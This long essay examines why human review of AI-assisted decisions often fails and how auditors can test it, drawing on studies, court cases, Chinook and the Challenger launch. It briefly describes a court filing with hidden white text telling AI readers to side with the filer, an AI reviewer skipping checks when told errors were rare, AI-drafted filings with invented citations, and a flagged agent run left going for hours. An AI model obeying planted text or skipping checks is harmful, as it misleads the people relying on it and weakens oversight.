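A reviewer can understand a score and still be wrong about what she is supposed to decide. The Allegheny tool estimates whether a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The hotline worker has to decide whether this call warrants an investigation, which also depends on what the caller said and whether someone investigated the family last month. If she thinks her job is to confirm the score, she will leave those facts out of her decision.

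A large European experiment suggests that reviewers may misjudge their task in a more serious way. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, wanted to know whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train "generic" AI models, which took account of gender and nationality, and "fair" ones, which did not. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring them or lending them money. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one.

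The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who were warned followed their AI just as often as the others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led participants to discriminate against both women and Italians.

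The professionals didn't follow either AI automatically. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A 45% override rate would look like vigorous oversight in a log, but it did not stop the discrimination.

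In interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's point of view. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. EU law, however, requires human oversight partly to protect people's fundamental rights. If a company relies on a recruiter to catch discrimination, but she thinks her task is to find the most productive candidate, nobody is looking for discrimination.

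The 13 interviewees were volunteers, so their answers can't show how common this misunderstanding is. In the experiment, participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicant had done, so they were right to look for good performers. Some of the reluctance to challenge an employer may also come from pressure rather than misunderstanding. Still, the interviewees' request for guidance suggests they didn't know what their employers expected them to look for.

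### A label that seems to leave no choice

If the Allegheny tool scores any child in a case at 18 or higher for the risk of removal from home, the worker sees the label "mandatory screen-in". She may still decline to investigate if her supervisor approves, although the label sounds like an order. The hotline workers evidently understood this, because they investigated only 66% of the cases with that label. But a new caseworker in the housing office who saw "mandatory stop" on her screen might well confirm every such case and sincerely tell an auditor that she had nothing to decide.

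A caseworker could also overestimate her power. Suppose the "reject" button only adds a note to the file, and the payment still stops unless a manager reads the note by Friday. If she doesn't know this, she will say she is free to reject recommendations, and she may have rejected dozens. An auditor who believes her will conclude that the office has a working safeguard.

### Thinking that someone else will check

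Large organisations often divide oversight among several people, sometimes for good reason. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues describe how this could work for an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews each result, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. They stress that someone has to allocate these tasks explicitly.

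Suppose two doctors check a tool's readings of scans. The radiologist looks only briefly because she believes her senior colleague rereads every scan. The senior colleague also looks briefly because she assumes the radiologist has looked closely. If each would catch 80% of the tool's errors working alone but now catches 30%, and they miss errors independently, together they catch 51%. Adding the second reviewer has made the process worse, although the record now has two names on it. Neither doctor is lazy or afraid, and each would probably look harder if she knew what the other was doing.

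### Knowing the task but checking too little

Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who makes none of these mistakes. A caseworker may know that 20 is a rank, that she is allowed to reject the recommendation and that nobody will look at the file after her, yet still confirm the recommendation without opening the bank statements. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into two types. In an omission error, a reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, she acts on a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. Research they review links the bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and finds less of it when people have to answer for their decisions.

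Making this caseworker stop and look might help her, but explaining the score again won't. In an experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Zana Buçinca of Harvard and colleagues recruited 200 people online and made it slightly harder for them to decide, for example with a checklist or a timer that prevented a quick answer. When the simulated AI was deliberately wrong, these people did better than people who received explanations, though they disliked the obstructions. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* reports that people relied too much on an AI search tool when it gave wrong information, and that colour-coded highlighting helped them spot the errors. The highlighting may have reminded them to check, but they may also have learned from it that the tool was less reliable than they thought, so it's unclear how much of their overreliance was automation bias and how much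 was misunderstanding.

In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola compared a chatbot that gave instructions, one that gave answers and one that gave both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), he writes that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when such a system later gave incorrect guidance. The 2026 article gives no figures for the size of the effect. Most systems for AI-assisted review give the reviewer an answer to approve. If the effect holds in offices, a reviewer who passed a test of her understanding in January could be checking much less well by June, with no change in what she believes about the system.

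### The same mark from a colleague and from a machine

Sometimes a reviewer has all the information she needs and still treats a machine's error differently from a person's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Each teacher saw one of two versions, in which the pupil had either four correct answers and deserved 8, making the mark too harsh, or one correct answer and deserved 2, making it too lenient. The teacher then entered the mark she thought right.

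| Mark the teacher saw | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.3 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

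Automation bias alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because teachers who only checked an AI's marks less carefully would have let its lenient marks stand more often too. The estimate for lenient marks is imprecise, but in an analysis of both versions together, the AI label also affected harsh marks differently from lenient ones. Teachers seem to have believed something about the AI that made its harsh marks more credible to them than its lenient ones.

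It is less clear what that belief was. Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the source of the mark after they had graded the exercise, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to 120%, so they can't be separate causes. If teachers did leave a mark alone because they thought the AI would answer for it, they made much the same mistake as the two radiologists. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to its superior ability. The effect of the label is much better established than the reason for it, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

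The AI label also accounts for only a small part of the teachers' errors. The original mark was three points from the fair one. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague had the correct answers marked in front of them, but their final marks were still more than 1.5 points off on average. An organisation that replaced the AI with a human marker would therefore still have most of the error.

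### What explanations change

An obvious remedy for misunderstanding is to have the AI explain its recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with advice based on several kinds of data. Some participants received one overall recommendation and others a separate one for each kind of data, with or without an explanation in ordinary language.

When the AI was right, explanations raised the share of participants who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it if given no explanation and 37.7% if given one, a difference that could be due to chance. If everyone who didn't override wrong advice followed it, then without explanations participants were 1.17 times as likely to follow correct advice as incorrect advice, and with explanations they were 1.20 times as likely. This likelihood ratio, the same kind as for approvals, barely changed. Explanations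 improved participants' decisions overall, mainly because participants agreed with the AI more often and it was often right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Research on doctors suggests the same. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises studies in which almost every type of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to an AI's advice, but did not necessarily help them recognise wrong advice. Lay people who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Spatola, citing a Stanford analysis, adds that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, chiefly when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output.

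In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI's screen could openly show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female", yet participants followed it as often as they followed the fair AI. An explanation can correct a reviewer's belief about how a system reached its answer, but the reviewer also has to know which kinds of reasons are grounds for rejecting that answer.

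### Workers who noticed that the score was wrong

Reviewers sometimes do much better than this. After Allegheny County introduced its child-welfare tool in August 2016, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so hotline workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared those scores with the correct ones for calls up to December 2017. Their data, which also cover the period before the tool, include 11,802 referrals in which the workers had a real choice.

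Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They did even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After an investigation, social workers offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases but in only 15% of the others. So the hotline workers had picked out families who needed help, even though the score understated the risk.

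These workers could listen to the caller and read the county's records for themselves, and they had learned to make the same decision before the tool existed. They didn't need to know that the score was faulty, as long as they didn't treat it as the whole answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well, and whether an explanation listing the incorrect inputs would have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from looking at the original records. They couldn't test either question because they were analysing past decisions. The 57% isn't an impressive result either, though some mislabelled families may have needed an investigation anyway.

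The study covered experienced people using a new and fairly simple tool in 2016 and 2017, and later work makes it harder to generalise from them. Spatola's findings suggest that such vigilance may fade as people get used to receiving answers, and the Greek teachers' response depended on the direction of the error. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) also describes earlier research in which caseworkers changed what they entered into an algorithm to get the score they needed. Good foster homes were scarce, and a different score could mean higher pay for the foster parents. Those caseworkers understood the system very well. A log would show them agreeing with its output, although they had in effect overridden it beforehand.

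### Questions that would reveal a mistake

An auditor won't find these mistakes by asking reviewers whether they understand the system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI discriminated, but participants who used it rated their understanding of it about as highly as those who used the fair AI did, and considered it just as fair. Some may have thought it fair to use gender if it predicted performance.

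The interviewers in that study asked more revealing questions. They showed participants the AI's output and asked, "What is this information telling you?" They then asked what the recommendation was, and whether the participant would follow it and why. An auditor in the housing office could ask the caseworker similar questions about a file the caseworker recently confirmed.

| What she may misunderstand | Question about the file | Answer that would reveal a mistake |
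|---|---|---|
| The score | Of 100 tenants with this score, how many have undeclared income? | "Nearly all of them", when the figure is 15 |
| Her task | What could you find in this file that would make you reject the recommendation? | "Nothing, I only check that the form is complete", when she should check the income |
| Her power to reject | What happens to the tenant's payment if you click "reject" now? | "It continues", when it stops unless a manager steps in |
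| Other people's checks | Who looks at this after you, and what do they check? | "A specialist reads it all again", when nobody does |

The auditor needs to find out the correct answers independently, because the manager may share the caseworker's mistake. For the third question, he could have someone reject a test case and see whether the payment stops. If he asks the caseworker, "Do you know that you may reject a mandatory case?", she will probably say yes because the question contains the answer. If most of the team gives the same wrong answer, the training or the screen is more likely to be at fault than any one person.

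He should also ask before the office runs a refresher course, since correct answers afterwards don't show what a caseworker believed when she confirmed earlier files. A caseworker who answers all four questions correctly may still be approving faulty recommendations. In that case, more training in how the system works is unlikely to help, and the auditor should look at how much time she has, what consequences she would face for rejecting a recommendation, and whether she opens the documents.

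## What happens before, beside and after the recorded review

A caseworker may have plenty of time, nothing to fear and a good understanding of her task, and still have no effect on what happens to a tenant. Suppose the AI system in a housing office recommends stopping a tenant's benefit. Months earlier, an analyst wrote the rule for which recommendations a caseworker checks, and this one qualifies. The software shows her a summary of the tenant's bank statements but not a letter from his employer explaining his extra income. She can choose "stop payment" or "continue payment" on her screen, but she can't use it to ask him a question. While she is reading, a colleague mentions that their manager has already discussed this tenant with the fraud team. She still chooses "continue payment", at 14:06. The benefit stops because the list a clerk sends to the payments department that evening was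 drawn up before lunch and doesn't include her decision.

The log's one entry, for 14:06, is accurate, but the log doesn't mention the analyst, the software's designer, the colleague or the clerk, all of whom could have influenced what happened to the tenant.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

An organisation that can't check everything may send reviewers only the outputs that an AI system seems unsure about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the effect of this rule depends on how the system is set up. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. It did this under eight setups, which varied, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason before answering. Judged against human coders' labels, the setups were about equally accurate, ranging from 68.2% to 70.3%.

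Yorke then applied one rule to all eight, flagging for human review any output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Yorke's percentages imply roughly these counts for the default setup and for one that asked the model to reason step by step first.

| | Default setup | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Labels that differ from the human coders' | 365 | 378 |
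| Outputs flagged for review | 432 | 11 |
| Differing labels among those flagged | 239 | 6 |
| Differing labels that nobody would review | 126 | 372 |

If the human coders were always right, a perfect reviewer could correct about two-thirds of the errors under the default setup and fewer than 2% under the other. Yet an organisation using either setup could say that a person reviews every output scoring below 0.99. Reviewers would be unlikely to notice the problem, because they would never see the errors that bypassed review.

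The routing was hypothetical, and Yorke did not observe any reviewers' decisions, so the study can't show how many errors people would have caught. The score is also questionable because the procedure reads it from one position in the model's output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The low figure of 0.9% may therefore reflect a badly chosen score rather than an overconfident model. An office could choose its score just as badly, so this explanation gives an auditor little reassurance.

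Reviewing only the questions on which the setups disagree has a different weakness, because it misses those where they all agree on a label the human coders didn't choose. All eight setups gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions that had a complete set of labels, but 191 of those shared labels differed from the coders', which is more than half of the differences under the default setup. Not every difference is an error. For example, the coders filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the setups filed it under social welfare.

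Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents. Under these policies, organisations are expected to test AI systems and have people oversee them, but they aren't consistently asked to report how outputs reach reviewers.

### What the reviewer sees and may choose

Even when a case reaches a reviewer, the AI system may have read text that she can't see. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a man representing himself hid tiny white text on the white background of his court filings. Most of it instructed any AI system that read the filings to agree with him. The Connecticut court wasn't using AI to decide the matter, so the trick failed. But if a clerk had been checking an AI summary against the filings, she could have read every visible word and still not known why the summary favoured him.

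Software can also influence a reviewer by arranging the evidence and suggesting what to write. Canada's immigration department processes visa applications with a tool called Chinook. According to Meurrens on Immigration, a legal website that draws on an affidavit filed in court, visa officers can see many applications at once on a single spreadsheet. They can create "risk indicators" and word flags to pick out applications that may need attention. The tool can also generate refusal notes. When officers open Chinook, they see a warning that it doesn't replace reviewing the documents. They are also warned that the generated notes may not reflect an officer's reasons, so the department evidently foresaw that risk.

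A generated paragraph in the file is weak evidence of what an officer was thinking, and an auditor who reads the applications one at a time won't see them as the officer did, in rows beside dozens of others. Officers may still have considered the documents.

### Half an hour on mute

A review on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch included a conversation that about half the participants couldn't hear. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed that conversation in 1986 from hearings and interviews.

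On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall overnight to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would harden in the cold and seal too slowly to hold back hot gas. In a conference call that evening with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida, they presented data from earlier flights. After the coldest of these, at 53°F (12°C), they had found black soot beyond the first ring. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, gave a written recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by Thiokol's position but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

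Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol stayed on mute for about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again, one with photographs and the other with a sketch, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a rationale for launching. A NASA manager asked for further comments, and nobody offered any. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed and faxed it.

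At about five the next morning William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw the fax and heard from his staff that the matter was settled. He knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, but testified that he didn't tell the officials in charge of the launch, because the signed document indicated that the cold wouldn't be significant. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 am and broke apart just over a minute later, killing all seven people on board.

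The fax was accurate about management's recommendation to launch, but it left out the engineers' continuing opposition. Thiokol's earlier recommendation was also in writing, so an auditor with every document from that evening could have seen that the company had reversed its position, but would have had to ask the people in the room why. Boisjoly told the Commission that no engineer had ever spoken in favour of launching. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the boosters would fail, and couldn't.

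The witnesses disagreed on some points. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the engineering facts, and Mason said someone had pointed out that O-rings with large cuts had still sealed in tests. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had asked for a reassessment. All of them were speaking after the disaster, and some had careers to protect. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of Mulloy's NASA centre, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also thought a launch that day would have been highly unlikely if the people who approved it had known all the facts. That is probably right, although officials'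 later claims that they would have stopped a fatal launch aren't the best evidence for it.

### The petition that reached the court

A reviewer may do her work properly and then have no control over which document goes out. A Florida lawyer said this happened to him, according to Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026). His petition cited a case that did not exist, and cited real cases for claims that do not appear in them. He said he normally had AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the text. He said he had done so here and removed the false citations, but had worked from the wrong version while making his final edits and filed the AI's original draft. He sent the court this explanation with what he said was the corrected petition.

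The court did not decide whether the lawyer's story was true, but ruled that filing the wrong draft didn't excuse his failure to verify the citations in it. The judges then examined the supposedly corrected petition and found a serious fault there too. The court had no jurisdiction to hear this kind of petition, a point settled since at least 1979, but the petition cited none of the cases establishing this. The judges held that even if the lawyer was telling the truth, his failure to find that law breached his duty of competence, and they referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

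If the lawyer's account is true, an accurate log of his review could have described a document that the court never received; if it is false, there might have been no such log. Hopkins, who works in the UK public sector, recommends tying each approval to a specific version. Software can do this by calculating a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the approved file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code, so a filing system could refuse any document whose code doesn't match the approved version's. A dated code would also have given the Florida court some evidence of whether the corrected petition existed before the filing. Filing the corrected version would have put fewer invented cases before the court, but the argument would still have been bad, because the lawyer also needed to find the missing law.

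The housing office has a similar weakness if its clerk can send a list that predates the caseworker's decision. The office should check that the payment instruction matches her latest decision, since it was stored correctly but the clerk didn't use it.

### Notes missing from Canadian visa files

In the dispute over Chinook, applicants and their lawyers wanted material that officers had used or produced before making a final decision. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, discusses *Ocran*, a 2022 case about a refused study permit. Chinook spreadsheets had not been kept or included in the court record, and the department filed an affidavit addressing whether this made the record deficient. The court dismissed the case on other grounds without deciding that question.

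Transcripts on openparliament.ca show that the matter also came up in Parliament, where MP Jenny Kwan asked whether the system retained or deleted officers' working notes on individual facts. A government witness told the committee that officers' determinations, decision notes and grounds for refusal all go into the department's main case system, and that the department did not delete determinations or their rationale. That answer doesn't clearly cover a doubt that an officer typed into a spreadsheet and never copied into the case system. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that the department did not answer directly when asked why some Chinook files couldn't be saved. It said that all the information in Chinook was available in its system of record.

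IRCC also objects to descriptions of Chinook as AI. Its *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a February briefing, describes Chinook as a tool that simplifies how officers see an applicant's information and has no AI or decision-making algorithms. But an officer can lose working notes in any software, with or without AI. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), the March briefing, adds that the department keeps no global statistics on the use of risk indicators and word flags, although any used on a particular application would appear in that application's notes. Without such statistics, an outsider can't readily compare refusal rates for flagged and unflagged applications.

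In May, IRCC's *CIMM* (2022) argued that *Ocran* supported its view that decisions made with Chinook were as defensible as any others. The judgment shows that a refusal written with the tool can be reasonable, but not that the record was complete, because the court didn't rule on that.

Later judgments have mostly favoured the government. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the judge in *Haghshenas* found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI had no bearing on whether it was reasonable. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants wanted the record to include the working notes, risk indicators and underlying spreadsheet. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Justice Battista's reply that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally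 relevant, if relevant at all" to assessing the reasons. According to CILA, he also held that courts should presume an officer considered all the evidence unless something indicates otherwise. An applicant who doubts that the record is sufficient can seek an order to produce the missing material.

This makes sense for a court, which has to decide whether the stated reasons justify the refusal. But for an auditor who wants to know whether the officer read the bank statements, the working notes may be the best evidence. The presumption could also trap an applicant, because she needs evidence that the officer overlooked something, and the notes are one of the few places she might find it. A production order would help her only if the notes still exist.

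### Signatures and ticks

Some records, such as signatures, imply a review that never took place. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026), citing court documents, reports that two lawyers in Mississippi admitted to electronically signing court filings without reviewing them. The filings, which colleagues had prepared with AI, contained invented citations.

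Hopkins describes a case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts of a court hearing carried the name, registration number and apparent signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. Reading the false transcript more carefully might have made them suspicious, but they needed a second source to confirm the suspicion.

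Surgery is a better place to study how often records are untrue than individual scandals, which can't show frequency. An observer can stand in the operating theatre and see whether staff actually go through the World Health Organization's safety checklist. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using surgical checklists was standard practice, though a statewide survey suggested that their use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained team members at ten hospitals recorded whether staff completed each part of the checklist. Across 854 observations, compliance was less than optimal and differed between surgical specialties.

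Other hospitals have used similar methods. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018), independent observers made snapshot visits to operating theatres at an Austrian university hospital, followed all three phases of the checklist and rated compliance on a four-point scale. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019), researchers interviewed staff at a Basel hospital about how they used the checklist and also watched operations, two years after the hospital introduced it.

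The Colorado results give good reason to distrust a general assurance that everyone uses the checklist. They don't by themselves show how often ticks are false, because a hospital's claim that the checklist is "standard practice" doesn't refer to a particular patient, as a tick does. To measure false ticks, an observer would have to compare what she saw in each operation with the form for it. She would probably still underestimate the problem, because staff may be more careful when they know someone is watching.

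### If the organisation logged everything

An organisation could respond by logging far more, which would have helped in several of these examples. A record of the cases that a routing rule held back would show an auditor how little the reviewers received, and the Florida lawyer's story could have been checked against a version history.

People have to decide what belongs in a log. Before the Challenger accident, NASA required each shuttle project to log anomalies from every flight and submit them for review. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, told the Commission that the booster project hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it. The readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight produced several inches of paper that didn't mention the O-ring problem.

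A complete transcript may also leave unclear whether someone refused to approve a decision. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. One of its vice-presidents testified that he told a NASA meeting Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered him describing a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and not asking NASA to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it also found that ice did not cause the accident. A recording would have shown which words the vice-president used, but it might not have settled whether they amounted to a refusal.

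People may also change their behaviour when they know their words are being logged. They could take sensitive discussions to a corridor or a private phone, and write entries meant to protect themselves. A visa officer who expects a court to read her working notes might stop writing down her doubts, which are what an auditor would most like to see. These fears are plausible, but the evidence here is thin. Most Boeing employees preferred telling a manager about safety concerns to using the company's reporting system, which suggests that people avoid a formal channel they distrust, but doesn't show that more logging makes them do so. The Thiokol managers left a shared line to talk among themselves, but no witness said they did it to avoid a record. Neither case includes a comparison of what people said or wrote before and after logging increased.

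Until someone makes that comparison, it seems sensible to start with facts that software can record automatically, since the reviewer can't word these defensively. They include the routing rule, the cases it held back, the documents on her screen and the version that finally went out. Yorke proposes a similar short assurance record, covering the tested version, the cases left out of the evaluation and the rule for sending outputs to review, but hasn't tested whether it works.

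Recording conversations is harder to justify, because it makes people less candid and may still not capture the reason for a decision. A recording of the Thiokol caucus would have preserved Boisjoly's objections and Mason's remark about the hats, but not Lund's explanation, because he realised only several days later that he had been trying to prove the wrong thing.

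## Testing the review through its records and through planted cases

An auditor who visits the housing office won't find the manager's instructions in the log, but he can check whether the log is consistent with other facts. It makes sense to start with the comparisons that need only a spreadsheet and the data the office already has, because others need invented cases or a second team of reviewers. Nearly every suspicious result also has a possible innocent explanation, which he has to rule out before he blames anyone.

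### How long the review took

The easiest test compares the time between opening and closing each case with the least time a competent person would need to read it. The auditor can estimate this minimum by timing experienced caseworkers from another office on a sample of files. If their fastest careful reading took eight minutes, he counts the confirmations that took less. He should look at the whole spread of times, because a caseworker who spends 16 minutes on half her files and ten seconds on the rest averages just over eight minutes. He can also multiply the minimum by the number of cases to check whether the team had enough hours to read them.

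Many very short reviews suggest that the caseworker was hurried or had stopped trying, but she may have read the papers before opening the file on screen, or the task may be quick. Airport security officers, for example, decide within seconds whether an X-ray image of a bag shows a prohibited item, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, and they catch most of the test items their employers show them.

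A reviewer may also skip checks because errors are rare. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every figure in a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. At 2%, skipping the check wastes an average of 12 minutes per draft. In the paper's test, an AI reviewer told that the error rate was 2% checked nothing in three out of four cases. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a caseworker could reason the same way without anyone pressing her. She would probably leave most of the harm of wrongly stopping a benefit out of her calculation, because it falls on the tenant.

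### Overrides compared with errors

The next test compares the override rate with the AI system's error rate. Someone has to measure the error rate by checking a random sample of the system's recommendations without relying on the caseworkers' decisions. If 20 of 400 sampled recommendations are faulty, the error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

If every override were correct, the share of faulty items that reviewers caught would equal the override rate divided by the error rate. Some overrides are mistakes, so this figure is a ceiling:

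share of faulty items caught ≤ override rate / error rate

In the earlier example, reviewers in both offices override 5% of items. The pressured reviewers' items are 20% faulty, so they can't have caught more than a quarter of the faults (they caught 21%). The free reviewers' items are 5% faulty, so they could have caught every fault or none, and the auditor learns nothing from the test. It can therefore expose bad review but can't confirm that review is good.

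An auditor can learn little from a low override rate without knowing the machine's error rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That seems too strict when the files contain few errors. If 0.5% of recommendations are faulty and a caseworker catches 80% of faults, she has a 45% chance of finding nothing to override in 200 files. At an error rate of 5%, that chance would be less than one in a thousand, and Ghanem's suspicion would be fair.

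Even then, the log may miss some overrides, such as those of the child-welfare caseworkers who changed an algorithm's inputs. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) recommends checking correction rates together with reasons and review times, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean desirable oversight. The Joint Research Centre's experiment was an example of frequent corrections without good oversight.

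An organisation worried about a low override rate may be tempted to reward overrides. Suppose the housing office expects each caseworker to reject 3% of recommendations, and one caseworker has 1,000 files, five of them with faulty recommendations. She needs 30 rejections, so she must reject at least 25 sound recommendations. She will probably choose cases where a rejection annoys nobody and a colleague can soon correct it. The target pressures her to override rather than approve, and makes the override rate useless as evidence. The item on inconsistent decisions in Colorado's list of evidence creates a milder version of this risk. An auditor who suspects token overrides can check whether overrides cluster at the end of the month, concern small sums or give the same stock reason.

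A better measure counts the errors that the reviewer missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track, for samples of AI-generated work, whether a human reviewed each output, what defects it had, and whether anyone found them during review, after it, or only once the work was in use. Counting missed errors gives the reviewer no reason to invent rejections, but the count will be too low because some errors are never found.

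### Comparing colleagues, hours and careers

If the office assigns files at random, caseworkers should reject similar numbers of them. A caseworker who rejects 5% of files on average will usually reject between about 20 and 40 out of 600, with the variation due to luck. A count of three would need another explanation, especially if everyone on a temporary contract has a similarly low count. The innocent explanations are that the files weren't really assigned at random, or that the low figure is right and the other caseworkers are too strict. The test also fails if the same manager frightens the whole team, because nobody will stand out.

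Comparing the same people at different times avoids that problem. The auditor needs the times of decisions and the dates of deadlines, quotas and shift changes. Suppose caseworkers reject 24 of 400 files in the early afternoon but only 8 of 400 in the hour before a five o'clock deadline. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred comparisons. The deadline may be responsible, but caseworkers may also save the easy files for last or be tired. To separate these explanations, the auditor can take days when the software fixed the order of files and compare the last hour before a deadline with the same hour on days without one. If rejections fall on both kinds of day, fatigue is the more likely cause.

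The most sensitive of these tests examines what happened to caseworkers who overrode often. It requires personnel records on shifts, pay, transfers and contract renewals, and data on whether each override stood and how soon it took effect. The delay matters because a refusal can come too late. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a person began looking at an AI agent's behaviour three minutes after a monitoring system flagged it, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours later.

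If frequent overriders lost their Saturday shifts and their colleagues didn't, the auditor should suspect reprisals. But some may have overridden often because they were bad at the job, which would give a manager a legitimate reason to act. The auditor should therefore compare caseworkers whose overrides were mostly correct with equally competent colleagues who overrode less. This comparison can't establish much in an office of five people. There may also be no reprisals to find because nobody dared to override, just as Black never has to intervene in Frankfurt's thought experiment. The auditor should keep the list of frequent overriders away from management.

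### Forty planted cases

In all these tests, the auditor doesn't know the correct answers for most items. He can avoid this by planting cases in the queue that contain known errors. In the housing office, he might invent a tenant whose bank statements clearly show that the "undeclared income" is a refund, and have the system recommend stopping the benefit. He must make sure software intercepts the case afterwards, so that no payment, letter or complaint reaches a real person.

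If he plants 40 faulty cases in each of the two offices with the same approval rate, the free reviewers should catch about 32 and the pressured ones about eight. Smaller tests give less precise estimates. The table shows the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with each result, using a standard 95% interval.

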